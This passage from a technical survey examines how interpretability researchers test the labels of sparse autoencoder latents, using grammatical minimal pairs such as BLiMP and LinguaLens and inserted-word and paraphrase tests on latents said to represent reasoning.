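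Most labels in earlier sections can't be tested exhaustively, because nobody can list every error in code or every way to draw an eye. A tester can still cover part of such a label completely, for example by putting every misspelling of `right` that swaps two neighbouring letters into the same Python function. This would show which of those misspellings activate the latent in that function, but not whether division by zero does. The tester would have to think of that error and test it separately.

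## Grammar latents: from one minimal pair to hundreds

In grammar, the attribute under test often has only two values, such as singular and plural, and the same change works for nearly every noun. A tester can therefore repeat one minimal pair hundreds of times with different words. A template such as "The [noun] near the [noun] [verb]" accepts too many words for anyone to try every combination, which is possible with a template for sums.

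### Where the pairs come from

Minimal pairs come from linguistics, where "bat" and "pat" show that English distinguishes the sounds *b* and *p*. Linguists who study sentence structure use pairs of sentences and ask speakers which one is acceptable. Researchers later adapted this to language models by checking which sentence the model assigns a higher probability.

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known English collection of minimal pairs. It has 67 kinds of contrast with 1,000 pairs each, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A program fills templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items, while earlier generated collections used fewer than 200. The two sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary items and differ in at most one. Twenty people judged five pairs of each kind, and the majority chose the intended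 sentence 96.4% of the time. GPT-2, a strong model at the time, picked it in 81.5% of the pairs. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) describes similar collections for Chinese and German.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that BLiMP's template-generated sentences often have little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had argued that an odd sentence like "Sam ran around some glaciers" does no harm, because both members of the pair are equally odd. That answers the objection about implausibility well, but not the one about variety, because a latent could respond to a contrast in one template and ignore the same contrast everywhere else.

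### Two units that remember the subject's number

A model's preference for the grammatical sentence doesn't show which of its units track the grammar. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked for such units in a recurrent network, an older type of model that reads one word at a time and updates a memory. They wrote sentences like "The boy near the car greets the guy", varying the words and making each of the first two nouns singular or plural, with 600 sentences for each combination. Then they silenced the network's 1,300 units one at a time and measured how often the network still preferred the right verb form.

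| Subject | Noun in between | Full network | Unit 988 silenced | Unit 776 silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | 99.2% | little change | little change |
| singular | plural | 87.2% | 54.2% | little change |
| plural | singular | 92.0% | little change | 48.0% |
| plural | plural | 99.0% | little change | 78.3% |

Guessing would give 50%, so without the relevant unit the network was close to chance when the nouns differed in number. Those rows are the important ones because if both nouns always had the same number, a unit for "the subject is plural" and a unit for "the latest noun is plural" would behave identically. The network has both kinds. Lakretz and colleagues found ten other units whose activity switched as soon as a second noun with a different number arrived.

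Silencing unit 988 made little difference on average in a collection of sentences from ordinary text, probably because few of them depended on it. Testing only on a large natural sample can therefore miss a unit whose effect is clear in a small set of well-chosen sentences.

### What else changes with the grammar

A change of grammar usually changes something else in every pair as well, and a latent may be responding to that.

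| Contrast | What changes along with it | Inputs that separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| singular to plural | the noun gains an *-s* | "the children" (plural without *-s*), "the lens" (*-s* without plural) |
| present to past | the verb gains *-ed* | "she went home" (past without *-ed*), "a talented singer" (*-ed* without past) |
| active to passive | "was" and often "by" appear | "she was by the door" (both words, not passive) |
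| correct to incorrect agreement | the verb gains or loses an *-s* | the same verb after a noun of the other number |

Varying the vocabulary exposes latents that respond only to particular words. A latent for the word "dogs" fires on "The dogs sleep" and not on "The dog sleeps", but it fails the test when the noun is "lawyers". A latent for nouns ending in *-s* would still pass with "dogs", "lawyers" and five hundred other regular nouns. To detect it, the tester needs irregular plurals and singular nouns that end in *-s*.

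Agreement errors need all four combinations of noun and verb:

| | annoys Tim | annoy Tim |
|---|---|---|
| The cat | correct | error |
| The cats | error | correct |

An error here is an interaction, in the sense used for misspelled and undefined names in code, because neither the noun nor the verb is wrong by itself. A tester who used only the bottom row could mistake a latent that fires on "annoys", or on any verb with an *-s*, for an error detector. In the top row, that latent would fire on the correct sentence but not on the incorrect one, which would reveal the mistake. BLiMP includes complementary contrasts where possible. For example, it contrasts "that chair" with both "that chairs" and "those chair".

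Switching a word between singular and plural can also change how many tokens it has. In the Pythia models, "uphold" is one token but "upholds" is two, "up" and "holds". Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, therefore kept only words whose singular and plural forms are both single tokens. They also removed words like "houses", which can be a plural noun or a singular verb. That left 1,700 noun pairs and 367 verb pairs.

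### "Plural nouns" or people?

Solinsky and Pakhomov needed that many because smaller sets had misled them. They were studying how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, predicts singular and plural verbs. A preference for "are" over "is" can reflect number, but also a change in the probability the model gives to forms like "is running". "Has" and "have" are affected by the perfect tense in the same way. These side effects average out only when the measure covers many verbs.

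A single pair of sentences was just as risky. With "The child plays" and "The children play", a tester could find a latent that fires only on the second and call it "plural nouns". But when they listed the words that most strongly activated several such latents in the model's embedding layer, which represents each token before the model takes context into account, the lists had different themes:

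| Latent | Strongest words include | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| we:108 | women, children, farmers, companies | people and organisations |
| we:1173 | lamps, trucks, buckets, batteries | objects |
| we:365 | songs, poems, churches, prophets | art, learning and faith |

All three favour plurals, so "plural nouns" is too broad for each of them. A tester who had varied the noun but used only people would have missed this. But the themes come from the strongest examples, and they overlap, since "teachers" and "dancers" appear for both we:108 and we:365. A better test would measure all three latents on all 1,700 noun pairs and compare people with objects at the same threshold. Solinsky and Pakhomov also suspect that the SAE splits some latents that belong together.

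Steering alone would have given a misleading picture of another latent, 4:mlp:961. Forcing it on at the end of sentences like "The man that the dog sees" consistently shifted the model towards plural verbs. Without steering, however, the latent tracked the number of "dog", not of "man", so the model was not using it to make the verb agree with the distant subject. Testing sentences whose two nouns differ in number revealed this, as it had for the recurrent network.

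They found almost no latents for singular nouns. They repeated the search on the embeddings of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, trying every latent, and found only one that was higher for singular nouns. They interpret this to mean that these models treat singular as the default and mark only the plural. A tester may therefore find a latent for one side of a minimal pair more easily than for the other, and failing to find a "singular" latent doesn't mean that the model doesn't distinguish singular from plural.

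### LinguaLens: 145 grammatical and other properties

*LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applied minimal pairs on a much larger scale to Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs for all 32 layers. Its 99 English and 46 Chinese properties come from linguistics textbooks and range from word endings and sentence structure to metaphor and politeness.

For each property, people wrote five sentences that have it and a counterfactual rewrite of each that lacks it. A language model expanded these five pairs to 50 (DeepSeek-R1 for Chinese, an OpenAI model for English), and people then corrected them. The volunteers who built the Chinese set reviewed the English one, and vice versa. Each rewrite was supposed to change as little as possible, keep the meaning and stay grammatical.

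Those rules are hard to satisfy together, and some of the published examples break them:

| With the property | Rewrite | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| He was able to stabilize the situation | He was able to stable the situation | no longer grammatical |
| ... to solidify their position in the market | ... to make their position in the market solid | changes the length and word order |
| Have you seen the blue notebook anywhere? | Have you seen blue notebook anywhere? | no longer grammatical |

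The last pair belongs to the property "information that speaker and listener already share", and a latent for the word "the" would pass it. Turning a passive into an active causes a similar conflict. Jing and colleagues suggest replacing "is eaten" with "eats", but turning "The apple is eaten" into "The apple eats" changes the meaning, and keeping it would require rearranging the sentence.

They scored each latent by whether the property is sufficient and necessary for it to fire. Write $s^+$ for a sentence with the property and $s^-$ for its rewrite. The scores are

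$$PS = P(\text{fires on } s^+ \mid \text{silent on } s^-)$$

$$PN = P(\text{silent on } s^- \mid \text{fires on } s^+)$$

PS, the probability of sufficiency, measures how often adding the property switches the latent on. PN, the probability of necessity, measures how often removing it switches the latent off. Both concern what makes the latent fire, not whether the model needs the latent to use the grammar. Their harmonic mean is the overall score, which is low if either part is low:

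$$FRC = \frac{2 \cdot PS \cdot PN}{PS + PN}$$

Suppose that a latent gives these invented results on 50 pairs for the passive:

| | Silent on the active rewrite | Fires on the active rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on the passive sentence | 36 | 4 |
| Silent on the passive sentence | 9 | 1 |

PS is 36 out of 45, or 0.80, and falls when the latent is unexpectedly silent. PN is 36 out of 40, or 0.90, and falls when the latent fires unexpectedly. The overall score is 0.85.

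The pair in the bottom right corner, where the latent fires only on the wrong sentence, counts towards neither score. A latent that fired only on the passive in 20 pairs and only on the active in 30 would therefore get a perfect 1.0 on both scores, despite firing on the wrong sentence in most pairs. The share of all pairs where the latent fires only on the right sentence, here 36 out of 50, is useful to report alongside the two scores.

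The threshold for firing is also unclear. Jing and colleagues set it at the latent's median activation over the dataset and count any activation at or above it as firing. If a latent has zero activation on most sentences, its median is zero, so an activation of zero would count as firing. Presumably their actual calculation treats zeros differently.

They kept the latents whose average activation changed most between the two sentences, ranked them by overall score and had GPT-4o judge whether each of the top ten matched the property. The table shows the average scores of the latents that passed this check, using at most the best three for each property and layer.

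| Level of language | PS, Chinese | PS, English | PN, Chinese | PN, English | Overall, Chinese | Overall, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Sentence structure | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Meaning | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Use in context | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

PN is higher than PS in every row, so these latents more often fail to fire when a property is present than fire when it is absent. English scores higher than Chinese in every category except sentence structure, and the gap is largest for word forms. These differences may be weak evidence of how well the model represents Chinese, because Mandarin words change their form much less than English ones, the two lists contain different properties, and different models wrote most of the sentences.

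A more direct comparison covers 24 properties that exist in both languages. The two languages shared latents more often for meaning and use in context than for word forms and sentence structure, and more often in the first 16 layers than in the last 16.

Jing and colleagues also tested three latents against look-alikes. The past-tense latent fired on 80 of 80 past-tense sentences and on none of the 80 sentences for each of the endings *-er*, *-ing*, *-less* and *-ness*. Latents for contrast between statements and for verbs without an object fired on 76 and 74 of 80 sentences, and never on their controls. These results are better evidence than the average scores. But the reported controls leave out what would be the hardest look-alikes for past tense, which are words that end in *-ed* but are not in the past tense, such as "talented", and participles such as "painted" in "The door will be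 painted".

A high score was often not enough by itself. Three linguists looked at where a sample of 290 candidate latents fired and rejected 169 of them, more than half. Their judgments agreed with GPT-4o's on 279 of the 290.

The effects on the model's output were uneven. When Jing and colleagues turned up latents for politeness, GPT-4o judged the text to be more polite in 60% of trials, compared with 32% for random latents. For past tense, the figures were only 12% and 4%.

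### Is there a latent for bad grammar?

The latents in *LinguaLens* mark properties that correct sentences have. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for latents that mark mistakes. They ran BLiMP's pairs through GPT-2, three Gemma 3 models and two Qwen3.5 models, with SAEs at four depths in each. For each latent, they averaged the difference in activation between the incorrect and correct sentences:

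$$\Phi_j = \frac{1}{N\,T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(z^{\text{bad}}_{i,t,j} - z^{\text{good}}_{i,t,j}\right)$$

where $z_{i,t,j}$ is the activation of latent $j$ at token $t$ of pair $i$. The highest-scoring latents, 15 in the case of GPT-2, were the candidates.

If these latents detect mistakes and lower the probability the model assigns to a sentence, silencing them should make incorrect sentences more probable without changing the probability of correct ones. Hardy and Padó turned this prediction into three criteria and compared the results with those from silencing random latents. The table shows how many of 13 grammatical phenomena met each criterion in at least one layer.

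| Criterion | GPT-2 | Gemma 270M | Gemma 1B | Gemma 4B | Qwen 2B | Qwen 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect sentences become more probable | 11 | 13 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Correct sentences hardly change | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Incorrect sentences change more | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| All three in the same layer | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only one phenomenon, in GPT-2, met all three with statistical significance, and no latent was shared by all the phenomena. Hardy and Padó conclude that the evidence for dedicated error detectors is weak and that their candidates often encode a sentence's general fluency.

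The result for correct sentences supports them, but it would also fit latents for particular word forms. A latent for verbs ending in *-s* can score highly on pairs like "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and silencing it would affect correct sentences that contain such verbs.

The third criterion is less reliable, because the published formula doesn't match its description. The formula compares the probabilities of the two sentences after the candidate latents are silenced, not how much each probability changed. For agreement between words like "that" and "chair" in GPT-2, silencing the candidates raised the log-probability of incorrect sentences by 0.185 and of correct ones by only 0.046. This is the predicted pattern, but it fails the criterion because the model still preferred the correct sentences. For certain badly formed questions, silencing lowered both log-probabilities,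 and lowered that of the incorrect sentences slightly more. This case passes the criterion even though it is the opposite of the prediction. The study is therefore good evidence that the candidates also affect correct sentences, but weaker evidence about whether they affect correct or incorrect sentences more.

### How many pairs are enough?

Two risks call for different numbers of pairs. One is that the latent fails on some share of the pairs the tester hasn't tried. By the formula used earlier for typos, if thirty randomly drawn pairs produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 pairs without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. One failure in thirty raises the limit to about 15%.

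The other risk comes from searching through a whole SAE. Suppose that a tester looks for latents with a higher activation on the plural sentence than on the singular one. A latent that has nothing to do with number, but is active on both sentences, might be higher on either with equal probability. If all $N$ latents were like this, the number expected to pass $n$ pairs by luck would be

$$\frac{N}{2^n}$$

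With 16,384 latents, the size of the SAE that Solinsky and Pakhomov trained on Gemma's embeddings, about 16 would pass ten pairs by chance and 0.016 would pass twenty. This overestimates chance passes, because most latents are inactive on both sentences and can't pass. But it underestimates how many latents partly related to the contrast would pass. The last column below therefore adds 100 latents that each pass 80% of pairs, such as a latent for plural nouns that refer to people, tested on a mixture of nouns.

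| Pairs passed without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Passes by luck among 16,384 | Passes among 100 imperfect latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 8,192 | 80 |
| 10 | 26% | 16 | 11 |
| 20 | 14% | 0.016 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 10% | 0.00002 | 0.12 |

Twenty pairs are enough to get rid of pure luck, but not of a latent that is wrong about a fifth of the time.

All these figures assume the pairs are independent. Fifty sentences that a language model expanded from five may share much of their wording and structure, and would then provide less evidence than fifty independent sentences. 600 sentences built from 20 nouns provide only 20 tests of whether a latent works for different nouns. Using 100 nouns once each supports the label "plural nouns" better than using ten nouns ten times each.

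Adding more pairs can't rule out a confound that changes in every pair. If every plural in the set ends in *-s*, a latent that responds only to that ending will pass the test for a plural latent, whether the set has ten pairs or 10,000.

### New pairs for the chosen latent

Selection also inflates the scores of latents that perform better than chance. A latent with a true pass rate of 80% has about a 5% chance of passing at least 45 out of 50 pairs. Among 100 such latents, about five will therefore score 90% or more and rank at the top. On new pairs, those five would pass about 80%.

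This affects the main scores in *LinguaLens*, because Jing and colleagues ranked the latents and calculated their scores on the same 50 pairs. The true scores are probably somewhat lower. The test with 80 past-tense sentences is less affected because, if all 80 were different, at least 30 can't have been among the 50 used to choose the latent.

A tester can't use the same pairs to find a latent and to test it. In a search through 16,384 latents, about 16 will pass ten pairs by luck, but a single latent chosen beforehand has less than a one in 1,000 chance of passing ten new pairs that way. If five candidates remain, the chance that at least one passes by luck is at most five times as high. The rule against reusing examples also applies to latents that researchers choose by contrasting reasoning with other text.

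The new pairs should also contain new words. Hardy and Padó set aside 20% of BLiMP's pairs for testing, dividing them by phenomenon. Since a program generated all the pairs from the same templates and vocabulary, the test pairs probably resemble the rest. A latent tied to one template, or to a few dozen verbs, could score well on both sets.

*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) uses a stricter division. It selects a group of twelve latents on 128 pairs about subject-verb agreement, then validates the group on another 128 pairs that share no word forms with the first set. For a second SAE, the validation words also exclude those used with the first SAE. A tester can do the same by dividing the nouns and verbs before writing any sentences, and reserving at least one sentence structure and all irregular plurals for the final test.

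## Latents labelled as reasoning: inserted words, look-alikes and paraphrases

No particular word or ending marks reasoning the way a verb form marks the past tense. Reasoning models are language models that write out their steps before they answer, and these traces contain many words like "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". A latent that fires in such text might represent a change of plan or only the word "wait".

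Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, separate these two labels with the sentences in the second and third rows below. Adding "wait" to one and replacing it in the other gives a factorial design:

| Input | "backtracking" | "the word *wait*" |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, the route is blocked; let's return and try another | fires | fires |
| The route is blocked; let's return and try another | fires | silent |
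| Please wait by the entrance | silent | fires |
| Please stand by the entrance | silent | silent |

Reasoning traces mostly contain sentences like the one in the top row, on which the two labels agree.

### The case for reasoning latents

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, searched for reasoning latents in a small reasoning model that the company DeepSeek built from Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the traces of a larger DeepSeek model with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems, and chose ten words that were much more common in the traces. They then gave each of the 65,536 latents in their SAE a score:

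$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = p_i \, H_i^{0.7} - q_i$$

Here $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share of all the latents' average activation near the ten words (from two tokens before to three after), and $q_i$ is its share everywhere else. $H_i$ measures how evenly the latent's activation is spread over the ten words, from 0 for a single word to 1 for all ten equally, so a latent that activates only around "wait" should score badly. Galichin and colleagues inspected the 200 highest-scoring latents and kept 46, which they interpreted as representing uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

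They also steered the model. Turning up latent 61104 raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 16 to 20 out of 30. Steering with another latent made the traces 14% to 21% longer, depending on the benchmark. They also trained SAEs on the original Llama model and then adapted them to the reasoning model and its traces. None of the 46 latents had a close match before the adaptation, but 60% had one afterwards.

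The activating texts can't show whether a latent represents reflection or only words typical of reflection, because the latents were chosen for being active near such words. Steering can't show this either, since a latent that only makes "wait" more likely could lengthen a trace. The gains in accuracy also may not be specific to these latents. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, steered the same model with the same SAE. Steering a latent selected by ReasonScore improved accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 3.9 points, and steering a random fifth of all the latents improved it by 3.6 points.

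The comparison with the original Llama model is harder to explain by vocabulary. When Galichin and colleagues adapted the SAE to the reasoning traces but kept the original model, only 4% of the 46 latents had a match. Its input contained the same "wait"s, so a latent for the word alone should have appeared there too. One possible reason it didn't is that later training changed the direction in which the model represents the word. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that their matching method could miss such a change.

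Lamsiyah and colleagues note that latents associated with reasoning can change a model's reasoning traces or strategies, but that tests with inserted cues and paraphrases can still cast doubt on the latents' labels.

### Choosing 100 candidates

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran both of those tests on six open models in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, the final, retitled version of the study whose firing thresholds appeared in the opening section. They set three conditions for a genuine reasoning latent. It must fire reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text. It must not respond to phrases such as "therefore" where there is no reasoning. It must also keep firing when a paraphrase preserves the logic.

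To find candidates, they took 1,000 passages from reasoning traces and 1,000 from the Pile, a large collection of general text, each at most 64 tokens long. The traces came either from hard mathematics problems or from general questions. For each latent they recorded the highest activation in every passage and calculated Cohen's $d$, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}^{R} - \bar{a}^{N}}{s}$$

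where $\bar{a}^{R}$ is the latent's average on the reasoning passages, $\bar{a}^{N}$ is its average on the ordinary ones, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how much passages of the same kind differ from each other. If the averages are 6 and 2 and $s$ is 5, $d$ is 0.8. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. In each setting (a combination of model, layer and reasoning collection), they kept the 100 latents with the highest $d$.

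The average $d$ of these candidates ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across the 14 main settings, which is a medium to large effect by convention but modest for a latent that is supposed to mark reasoning. In one setting, Ma and colleagues also ranked latents by how often a random reasoning passage activates them more than a random ordinary passage does. The top 100 averaged only 67%, where chance is 50%. Many candidates therefore barely met the first condition.

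The two groups of passages are also far from minimal pairs. They differ in subject, style and format as well as in reasoning, so a latent for equations or for first-person explanations can have a high $d$. A latent for reasoning in general should rank high for both mathematics and general questions, but in the Gemma 3 models the two top-100 lists shared only 11 to 32 latents. Ma and colleagues examined context-dependent latents that appeared on both lists and found that these too responded to things like mathematical notation and formal phrasing.

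For the DeepSeek model, they used Galichin and colleagues' SAE but chose their own 100 latents from it and do not report results for the 46. Their study therefore tests a common way of finding reasoning latents, but doesn't directly refute the labels of those 46.

### Inserting words into ordinary text

For each candidate latent, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and the two-token and three-token sequences with the highest average activation in the reasoning passages. They inserted a few of these into ordinary passages and calculated Cohen's $d$ again, between 500 altered passages and 500 unaltered ones. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage, or replacing random words with them. They then classified the latent by the largest of the eight values.

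| Setting | Token-driven ($d$ at least 0.8) | Partially token-driven (0.5 to 0.8) | Weakly token-driven (0.2 to 0.5) | Context-dependent (below 0.2, or not significant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27, mathematics | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22, mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek model, layer 19, mathematics | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| DeepSeek model, layer 19, general questions | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
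| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13, general questions | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

In the main settings, between 45% and 90% of the candidates fell into one of the three token-driven classes, and 23% to 66% were fully token-driven. The distinction between classes matters because a small $d$ means only a small shift in average activation. If activations followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.2 would mean that a random altered passage activates the latent more than a random unaltered one about 56% of the time. A weakly token-driven latent may never cross a reasonable firing threshold on the inserted words.

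Taking the largest of eight results rarely produces false alarms here. With 500 passages on each side, chance typically moves $d$ by only about $\sqrt{2/500} \approx 0.06$, so a latent that doesn't respond at all would reach 0.2 on any of the eight methods less than 1% of the time. The rule is severe because a latent that responds strongly under one method counts as token-driven even if it doesn't respond to the words under the other seven.

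A more serious gap is that the test compares the altered passages only with unaltered ones. Three stray words make a passage odd, and some latents may respond to the oddness. Inserting three words that the latent normally ignores would control for this.

The share of the response to reasoning text that the inserted words reproduce depends on whether means or medians are compared. For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22 on mathematics, the candidate latents' mean activation was 417 on ordinary passages, 550 after the best insertion and 558 on reasoning passages, so the words closed 94% of the gap. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure the words closed only 36% of the gap. A few latents with very large activations probably dominate the means.

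A strong response to an inserted word doesn't prove that the latent detects the word. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in part of the training data for Olmo-3-7B. The openings that gave the model its highest accuracy on mathematics problems also made its later activity more like its activity on reasoning traces. An inserted "Okay" might therefore put a model into the state that the latent represents.

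The activation at each token would help distinguish a latent for a word from a latent for a state. The first should fire on the inserted word and then stop, while the second should stay active over the text that follows. Ma and colleagues use the highest activation in the passage, which doesn't show how long the latent stays active. In the one setting where they compare ways of inserting the words, putting them at the start had the largest effect for about 70% of the latents. A cue at the start can also affect the most later text.

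Lin and colleagues repeated the insertion test on the DeepSeek model. They also measured how widely the influence on each latent's activation is spread over the current token and the ones before it. If $p_t$ is the share of the influence that comes from token $t$, the spread in bits is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

which is 0 if a single token has all the influence and $\log_2 n$ if $n$ tokens share it equally. At layer 19, the token-driven latents averaged 4.38 bits and the context-dependent ones 4.68, equivalent to equal influence from about 21 and 26 tokens. The context-dependent latents do use more context, but the gap is small. "Word detector" is probably too narrow a label for many token-driven latents.

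### Look-alikes and paraphrases

A latent that does not activate on inserted words might still activate on a longer phrase or a style of writing. Ma and colleagues therefore used Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples for up to 20 context-dependent candidates in each setting. Gemini wrote the close negatives, whereas an earlier method by Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi selected them by similarity.

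Gemini received the latent's top tokens and some of its strongest reasoning passages, with the activation at each token. It proposed what the latent detects, then wrote five look-alikes that fit the proposal but were supposed to contain no reasoning. It also wrote five paraphrases of the reasoning passages that were supposed to keep the meaning and change the wording. A look-alike counted as a counterexample if its activation exceeded half of the latent's maximum, and a paraphrase counted if its activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three counterexamples of each kind. Gemini then gave a verdict on the latent.

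Latent 4010 in Gemma 3 4B is one of the clearest cases:

| Input | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning passage | "I need to figure out the total number of stamps Lily started with" | fires |
| Look-alike | "First, I need to wipe the table." | fires |
| Paraphrase | "She lost 1 stamp so subtraction is the right step." | silent |

According to Gemini's analysis, this latent fires on the "I" in "First, I need to", whatever comes next. It was classed as context-dependent only because inserting up to three tokens at a time didn't activate it enough. A latent can therefore be classed as context-dependent without representing anything abstract.

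None of the 248 latents tested in the main settings passed, and Gemini's confidence rating was high for 236 of these verdicts. Another 117 latents from Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models also failed. Ma and colleagues print full results for one setting with 20 latents, and most of the labels there describe first-person planning, such as "I need to" or "I should". This may be partly because such phrases seem to appear constantly in the traces from the collection of general questions.

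They also steered Gemma 3 12B with its three top-ranked candidates. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell for two of them and stayed the same for the third. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to as low as 13.6%. These results are weak evidence about the labels, because pushing a latent to twice its maximum activation can damage a model's output whatever the latent represents.

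### Would a good latent have passed?

Ma and colleagues do not report running the same procedure on any latent with a well-supported label. Without that control, we can't tell how often the procedure would reject a correct label. The past-tense latent from *LinguaLens*, which made no errors on its look-alikes, would be a good candidate. Gemini would write sentences that resemble the past tense without using it, and paraphrases that keep it. If Gemini soon found three counterexamples of each kind, the reasoning latents' failure on this test would be much weaker evidence against their labels.

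The latents that failed could provide another control. If latent 4010 detects "First, I need to", then in a similar search it should be hard to find a sentence that contains this phrase but doesn't activate the latent, or one that activates it without containing anything like the phrase.

The counterexamples themselves also need checking. They count on the basis of activation alone, and Ma and colleagues report no check by people of whether the look-alikes lack reasoning or the paraphrases preserve it. Some of the published ones are doubtful:

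| Latent | Counterexample | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 14872 | look-alike: someone works out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom by looking for pre-drilled holes | drawing a conclusion from evidence is reasoning |
| 4510 | look-alike: a prisoner plans an escape through a ventilation shaft | planning the steps towards a goal is reasoning |
| 491 | paraphrase: "Surrounding information allows AI systems to interpret user intent correctly" | states a conclusion and leaves out the planning |

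If the label were "planning", a latent should fire on the escape (a positive test) and not on the sentence about AI systems (a negative test), which is what happened. These latents had other counterexamples, so "planning" may also be wrong for them. But "reasoning" is vague enough that a tester should decide what it covers before anyone writes the tests. "Backtracking" or "drawing a conclusion from a premise" would be easier to check.

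### How rare were the counterexamples?

The wide gap between the two thresholds favours the latent. But the search has up to 50 attempts of each kind and needs only three successes. Suppose that a latent fails on a fixed share of the look-alikes and on the same share of the paraphrases, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of finding three counterexamples of each kind is then:

| Failure rate | Within ten rounds | Within two rounds |
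|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 79% | 0.5% |
| 30% | almost 100% | 38% |
| 40% | almost 100% | 69% |
| 50% | almost 100% | 89% |

A latent that gave the right result on 90% of tests would usually end up with three counterexamples of each kind, as would one that was right half the time. With no limit on the number of rounds, any latent with a failure rate above zero would eventually reach three of each.

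Ma and colleagues report that the search took no more than two rounds for 75% of the latents and reached the limit of ten for only three. These figures cover 153 latents, and the paper does not explain why. If every latent had the same failure rate, that rate would have to be about 40% to produce this result. Counterexamples were therefore common among the texts that Gemini wrote, which makes the conclusion more convincing than the stopping rule alone would.

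That failure rate comes from texts written to defeat the label. It could be much lower on ordinary text, where people rarely write "First, I need to" in a passage that contains no reasoning. Small edits chosen for their effect on the model can also change which latents fire, so a thorough enough search may find counterexamples to almost any label.

### Measuring a failure rate

Wang and colleagues measured failure rates directly. They searched the model Qwen3.5-9B-Base for latents for five kinds of reasoning, including planning, backtracking and induction. They fixed the choice of latent and its firing threshold before running the final tests. One set of test passages kept the reasoning but removed the words that usually signal it, and another kept the words but removed the reasoning. They reported the share of the first set on which the latent fired and the share of the second on which it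 correctly did not fire.

For backtracking, latents from two ordinary SAEs detected less than 5% of the passages without the usual words, which agrees with what Ma and colleagues found. But Wang and colleagues also trained an SAE on the model's average activity over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, instead of its activity at each token. The backtracking latent from that SAE detected 66% of the passages without the usual words. Wang and colleagues report that latents from this SAE also largely ignored passages that had only the words.

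A list of counterexamples would hide this difference, because a latent that misses 34% of such passages would almost certainly fail to activate on at least three of 50 paraphrases, and so would one that misses 95%. The result also partly makes up for the missing control, because it shows that some latents can do fairly well on tests of this kind, although it doesn't show that they would have passed Gemini's search.

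Lin and colleagues give each latent a graded score for paraphrases. Write $z_{\text{orig}}$ for the activation on an original passage, $z_{\text{base}}$ for the activation on an unrelated one and $z_{\text{new}}$ for the activation on a changed version of the original. The share of the response that survives the change is

$$R = \frac{z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{base}}}{z_{\text{orig}} - z_{\text{base}}}$$

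The score is the median $R$ for paraphrases of the original minus the median $R$ for versions with the original tokens in random order, which keep the words but destroy the meaning. For example, two hypothetical latents might both have an activation of 10 on the original and 0 on the unrelated passage. If the first has 6 on the paraphrase and 3 on the shuffled version, it scores 0.3. If the second has 1 and 9, it scores −0.8, as expected of a latent for particular words.

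The median score rose steadily from the token-driven class to the context-dependent one, so the inserted-word and paraphrase tests broadly match on which latents depend on wording. Shuffling is a useful control because a low $R$ for the paraphrase might only mean that the latent is sensitive to any change. The control is imperfect, because a latent for the phrase "First, I need to" would respond to neither the paraphrase nor the shuffled version, and would score close to zero.

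### Why an SAE might keep the cue and lose the reasoning

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect latents for cues. They imagine the model's activity on reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

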